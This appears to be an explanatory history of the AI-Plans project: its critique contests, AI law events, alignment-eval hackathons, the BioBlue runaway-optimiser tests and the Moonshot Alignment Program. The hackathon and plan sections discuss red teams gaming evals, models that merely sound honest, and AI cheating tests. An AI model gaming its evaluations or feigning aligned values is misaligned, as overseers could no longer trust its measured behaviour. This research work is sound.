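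Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After the discussions, agreement was only 49% across all judgments, but 68% for those in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Agreement rose to 77% when the study kept only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points and limited how often one proposal could appear. The best AI model matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

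In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more closely.

AI-Plans had asked its contestants to hold discussions and state how confident they were, but there is no sign that the December judges discussed their marks or reported how sure they were. In a few minutes of discussion, Segerie and Soares could at least have found out that they meant different things by "accuracy".

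### After December

AI-Plans had promised to send the main points from the December contest to the researchers whose plans it covered, so they could improve their work. The contest announcements and results don't mention any author who changed a plan in response. NicholasKees and janus engaged with criticism of their plan, but they had written that criticism themselves. The AI-Plans team could fairly claim to be quick. In January 2024, it wrote that it had been the first to publish detailed critiques of OpenAI's paper, which was then about a month old.

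In the December results, AI-Plans invited people to judge future critique-a-thons, which it said it held every two months. There is no sign of a fourth. The next event on Kumar's forum account, Iknownothing, after those results is a contest about AI law.

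## Hackathons, a research programme and a turn to law

After the December critique-a-thon, AI-Plans tried a contest about AI law before it moved into research in 2025.

### The first law contest

Around the end of 2023, Kumar wrote from his forum account, Iknownothing, that people in AI safety tend to underestimate how useful liability and an established duty of care could be. When he announced the *AI Law-a-Thon*, he asked lawyers to sign up by 1 February, almost certainly in 2024, since the announcement followed the December 2023 results.

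He planned it as a one-day event. Participants would spend the first 90 minutes looking for recent technical breakthroughs that might make new policies possible. For each breakthrough, they would post its release date, a possible policy and the closest existing policy. They would spend the next half hour checking the finds for mistakes, then pair up for a two-hour debate. Partners would argue for and against a proposal and then swap sides, as in the critique-a-thons. Each pair would then have two hours to write either a draft policy of up to five pages or an argument against having such a policy.

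Kumar's example was machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. If it worked well, the law could give people a stronger right to make AI systems forget them. One commenter called this "the wrong path to take" because companies often had no right to the data. They argued that copying protected works into commercial datasets without permission breaks copyright law, and that collecting personal data without letting people see or erase it breaks privacy law. Kumar replied that someone could argue this in the debate and that the pair might agree. That was fair, but the schedule still started with what new technology allowed rather than whether companies were obeying existing law.

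The contest took place, and in summer 2025 AI-Plans published a comment from a participant who had enjoyed the debates and workshops. None of the policy drafts seems to be public.

### Why low training loss is not enough

A year after the law contest, AI-Plans turned to alignment evals, tests meant to measure whether a model has the values its training was supposed to give it. In *Making progress bars for Alignment*, Kumar compared alignment with research on making AI more capable. A model with a perfect score on several hard capability tests might not be as generally capable as a person, but it is probably closer than a model that scores zero. He thought alignment had few comparable measures. He thought only one of the four tests he named measured robustness, and only against prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. None measured whether a model's values would survive as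 it became more capable.

Developers can already watch a model's training loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the ones they want. If the loss falls during training on examples of good behaviour, the model has learned some pattern in those examples. AI-Plans argued that the pattern might not be the intended values. A model that has learned to be honest could have the same loss as one that has learned to sound honest in familiar situations. The difference might appear only later, when the model is more capable or has more power.

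### Ten versions of one model

The first hackathon ran from 25 January to 2 February 2025 and the second from 26 April to 3 May. For both, AI-Plans offered ten versions of one base model, trained with different preference optimisation methods. These included DPO, IPO and PPO, the algorithm that RLHF commonly uses. Because the versions started from the same model, differences in their test results should come from the method, provided each method also had the same data and a similar amount of training. Even then, a good method can do badly with poor settings.

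The comparison also depends on the test. Participants could join a blue team, which built or improved tests, or a red team, which looked for models that scored well without having the intended values. AI-Plans' *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* (2025), the event page for April, suggested among other things that blue teams use a cross-coder, which compares what two models have learned internally. Such a test might detect a change that the model's answers don't show.

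Before the January event, Kumar noticed that if a red team trained a model to get a high score, the judges would have to decide whether the team had fooled the test or had "somehow done alignment". To do so, they would need another way of knowing the model's values, and the hackathon was being held because there wasn't one. Kumar wanted judges with experience in machine learning, alignment and evals, which would help but not remove the problem.

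The April hackathon was cheap to run, with three prizes of $50 and up to $50 per team for computing costs. Teams of two to five people had to submit their code and a two-page summary. The event page lists "159 Went", and Kumar later described both hackathons as having more than 150 people. Because the events were online, the April figure may include people who registered but did little or no work. In his accounts, Kumar mentions several teams that continued afterwards, but does not say how many submitted a project.

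He thought the January event had been disorganised and the April one had gone really well. He singled out AbliterationBench from the January event, calling it one of the first tests of language models based on interpretability. The clearest result from April came from Martin Leitgab, who has a PhD in nuclear physics. Leitgab wrote that his team had developed its project into a paper, and that a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference, had accepted it. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference, but the acceptance was still a judgement from outside AI-Plans. AI-Plans chose to publish Leitgab's account as a testimonial, so it doesn't show how a typical team did.

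### BioBlue

BioBlue, a set of tests by Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Susan Kuriakose, probably also came out of a hackathon. In another published testimonial, Shruti Datta Gupta, an engineer at Adobe, wrote that she had loved working on her team's hackathon project and learning from "both Roland and Sruthi". She doesn't name the project, but she is the third author of the forum post about BioBlue. The lead author, Pihlakas (2025), thanked Kumar more generally, for discussions and shared links, in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for follow-up work.

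Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested the idea that language models are safer than the "runaway optimisers" of older AI safety arguments, which pursue one goal without limit, like an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. People often assume that a language model will not behave this way because it predicts text. The researchers gave models simple tasks lasting many steps. After every action, the model received the current figures and a reward in text. The forum post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, describes how two models performed.

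| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Use a resource without stopping it from growing back | One model used too little, and the other used too much but never exhausted it |
| One target | Keep one quantity near a set level despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both models pushed one quantity far too high and sometimes ignored the other |
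| Diminishing returns | Divide a limited harvest between two goods, each worth less as the model collects more of it | Both models often collected only one good |

The result for two targets is the strangest, because the models could already manage one. Exceeding a target was harmful, and the rewards reflected this, but one model still took larger and larger amounts at each step. The models had plenty of room left for text when they failed, so running out of memory doesn't explain the failures. They had also often done well at first.

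In the diminishing-returns task, a model scores lower if it concentrates on one good. For example, suppose the value of each good is the square root of the amount collected, and the model can collect ten units in total. Five units of each are worth about 4.5, while ten units of one good are worth about 3.2. If every unit had the same value, both choices would be worth ten and balancing them would gain nothing. Pihlakas and colleagues suspected that AI companies train models with this simpler kind of sum, so the models never learn why balance matters. They also suggested that a model may start copying its own recent actions, or that long, repetitive tasks push it into a state similar to stress or boredom. The tests did not distinguish between these hypotheses.

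Pihlakas later proposed testing the copying explanation by deleting the history of the model's actions. The model doesn't need that history to choose well, because the latest figures contain all the necessary information. If the failures stopped, the history was probably causing them. If they continued, the model might still be reacting to the unbalanced figures, or something else might be wrong.

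The authors' descriptions of how often the models failed are hard to reconcile and too imprecise to give a failure rate. In June 2025 Pihlakas wrote that models "occasionally flip" into pursuing one goal. The forum post describes failures on two of the tasks as happening "frequently", but adds that some runs succeeded to the end. The abstract of the paper, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose revised in February 2026, describes failures that "emerge reliably" after a period of competent behaviour.

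It is also unclear whether BioBlue measures a model's values or its ability to manage a long task, a question the authors raised. When they explicitly told the models to balance the two goods, performance improved considerably, which suggests that the instructions were part of the problem, but some failures remained. Kumar later listed a team's discovery that "LLMs are maximizers" among AI-Plans' breakthroughs, apparently meaning BioBlue. That claim is too strong, since both models largely succeeded when they had only one target.

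BioBlue found a kind of failure that a test made of single questions would miss. But it didn't answer the hackathon's question about training methods, because it didn't compare ten versions of one model. Kumar later wrote that an AI-Plans team was working on that comparison with versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### From tests to a plan of Kumar's own

During 2025 Kumar also drafted a plan for alignment and asked for criticism of it. Researchers would build evals, try to cheat them, and use the failures to build better ones. They would then test many alignment methods with the evals that survived and try to explain why some methods worked better than others. He hoped this would eventually lead to a mathematical proof, with as few assumptions as possible, that a method worked.

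One reader preferred parts of this to AI companies' much longer plans, because the companies did too little to break their own tests. The reader doubted that any test would stop a superintelligent AI from cheating just because human researchers had failed to cheat it. Kumar agreed, and said the tests were ultimately a tool for doing useful theoretical work faster. The reader also wanted him to explain why he rejected the companies' usual plan of aligning weaker models and using them to help align stronger ones. Kumar dismissed that plan in strong terms but gave little argument.

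He had himself noticed that most evals don't define exactly what they measure, so it is hard to say when somebody has cheated one.

### The Moonshot Alignment Program

By then Kumar had read more than 120 alignment plans, and he thought the vast majority did not try to solve the hard part of the problem. Soares had made a similar complaint about the critiques in December 2023. Kumar meant the Moonshot Alignment Program to get people working on that part directly. He wanted methods for putting values into a model, with strong evidence that the methods would still work as the model became much more capable.

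The programme was free and part-time, and the planned dates were 2 August to 6 September 2025. Teams of three to five people could choose from four tracks or propose something else:

- Agent foundations theory, which uses mathematics to describe agents and how they come to have values
- Applied agent foundations, which builds and tests such agents
- Neuroscience-based alignment, which designs AI systems using ideas about how the brain represents values
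- Improved preference optimisation, which looks for better ways to train models on human judgements

In the first week, teams would review earlier attempts and decide what evidence would support their method. They would spend the next two weeks building a working version and testing it at increasing scale. In the fourth week they would try to break it, and in the fifth they would write up the results and prepare a poster. Senior researchers would vote on the best projects at an online poster session, followed by a job fair.

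Each participant had to commit at least ten hours a week, or about 50 hours in total, so a team of five would have about 250 hours. That might be enough for a useful small experiment, but it is very little time to show that a method will work on a superintelligent AI.

Applicants first sent a CV and estimated how likely they were to have the time. They then took a timed test of 15 multiple-choice questions on their chosen tracks. Those who passed could form a team and submit a proposal, and Kumar's team would judge how well they improved it after feedback. The mentors included Abram Demski, who studies how an AI system could trust the successors it builds, and Cole Wyeth, a PhD researcher at the University of Waterloo who works on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent.

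### What went wrong

Kumar reported 298 sign-ups, some good talks and many strong applicants. He thought the marketing had gone fairly well but said he had run the programme "extremely badly". It started two weeks late, the research guides weren't ready, and he had failed to coordinate a lot of things properly.

Much of the delay came from a promise of personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, which would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each. Kumar had expected to share the work, but found that he was the only person on the team with the necessary technical knowledge, understanding of alignment research, communication skills and several free hours a day. The team also spent several days fixing software that a teammate had built to rank the applicants by comparing them in pairs. Kumar concluded that reviewing by hand would have been faster.

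Kumar had thought that guides giving a general introduction to each track would be manageable, but he and his more technical colleagues first had to read a great deal and learn new mathematics. His comments also suggest that the programme wasted some of the mentors' time, because arrangements were vague and too few people joined their research.

He said that next time he would allow at least three months to prepare, start with a reading list, ask experienced researchers for help earlier, and give mentors clear schedules. Only the first 50 applicants would get free feedback, and up to 50 more could pay $10 for it. He also brought a more technical researcher onto the team.

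These changes address the delays he described, but not how much a team could achieve in 50 hours per person, and he doesn't name any finished project in his review. The hackathon tasks were small enough for a team to finish in a week, such as building a test or a way to cheat one, and at least two participating groups went on to write papers.

### Pairing lawyers with researchers

AI-Plans held its second law event in London and online on 25 and 26 October 2025. Katalina, an organiser with industry experience who was working with Kumar for the first time, announced it in *AI Safety Law-a-thon*. She recruited most of the lawyers through her own contacts and professional networks. More than 45 signed up in the first two days, but the event still needed at least 40 technical people. The final count on the event page was "140 Went".

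Each team at AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* paired a lawyer with a technical researcher. The event page lists three challenges about who should pay when an AI system causes harm. One concerned discrimination by a system that several companies had helped build or sell. Another asked teams to prepare a countersuit against a large AI provider whose contract made its customers responsible for most harms. The technical partner would explain which faults began in the provider's model and which records, such as safety test logs, the lawyer should demand.

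The remaining challenge dealt with a mistake a court might make when a company adapts a provider's model and the result harms someone. The court might test the original model, fail to reproduce the harm, and blame the company that adapted it. But tests can easily miss a rare fault. If the original model goes wrong once in 1,000 uses, 100 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Explaining this is a good use of a researcher's knowledge, and a lawyer could apply the explanation without any opinion about superintelligence.

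A commenter with a legal background worried that there was no preparatory reading and that the event would be a pleasant social occasion with little substantial work. Katalina replied that confirmed participants received materials in advance. Five advisers, including Segerie, were to judge the work. None of the legal arguments or risk reports from the weekend seems to be public.

Another forum user asked Kumar what the lawyers wanted to know, and doubted that AI safety researchers had much to offer. The user mainly worried about human extinction, for which legal liability makes little sense. Kumar had described a less direct benefit, saying he thought the event could help reduce the money going to OpenAI and other leading companies by billions of dollars and increase investment in safety.

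### Courses for company lawyers

In 2026 Kumar made this approach the main work of AI-Plans. In a notice seeking a co-founder, he wrote that the project was making courses to help companies' lawyers sue AI firms and negotiate better contracts with them. He said it would occasionally do alignment research, but as a much lower priority. He offered $200 to anyone who recommended a person he then worked with happily for two weeks.

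Kumar expected the courses to change legal precedent, which would make it harder for AI companies to raise money and pay for training new models. The October sign-ups show that lawyers are interested in the subject, but not that they will buy a course or bring a case because of one. Neither a settlement nor a better contract sets a precedent. Even if an AI company clearly lost in court, investment would fall only if investors expected the costs to be large compared with the profits. The notice gives no example or estimate of any of these effects.

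Better contracts could also increase AI use, because a company that is nervous about AI may buy more of it once the provider agrees to pay for certain failures. The provider would then have a reason to prevent those failures, which is good for safety, but it might also earn more money to train the next model.

Kumar's argument about record-keeping is stronger because it doesn't depend on winning in court. The courses would help companies keep better internal logs, which he thought would make it easier to catch "warning shots", incidents that reveal a serious danger before a catastrophe. A company that wants to prove a provider's model was at fault has a good reason to keep them. It may also want to keep them private, especially during a lawsuit, so somebody would still have to tell researchers or regulators about the incident.

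He also hoped the work would make governments more likely to shut AI companies down. This is the least supported part of the argument, since the notice doesn't explain how lawsuits over contracts would persuade a government to do that. If a co-founder had an idea that they both thought more likely to prevent an AI catastrophe, Kumar would be "very happy to do that instead".
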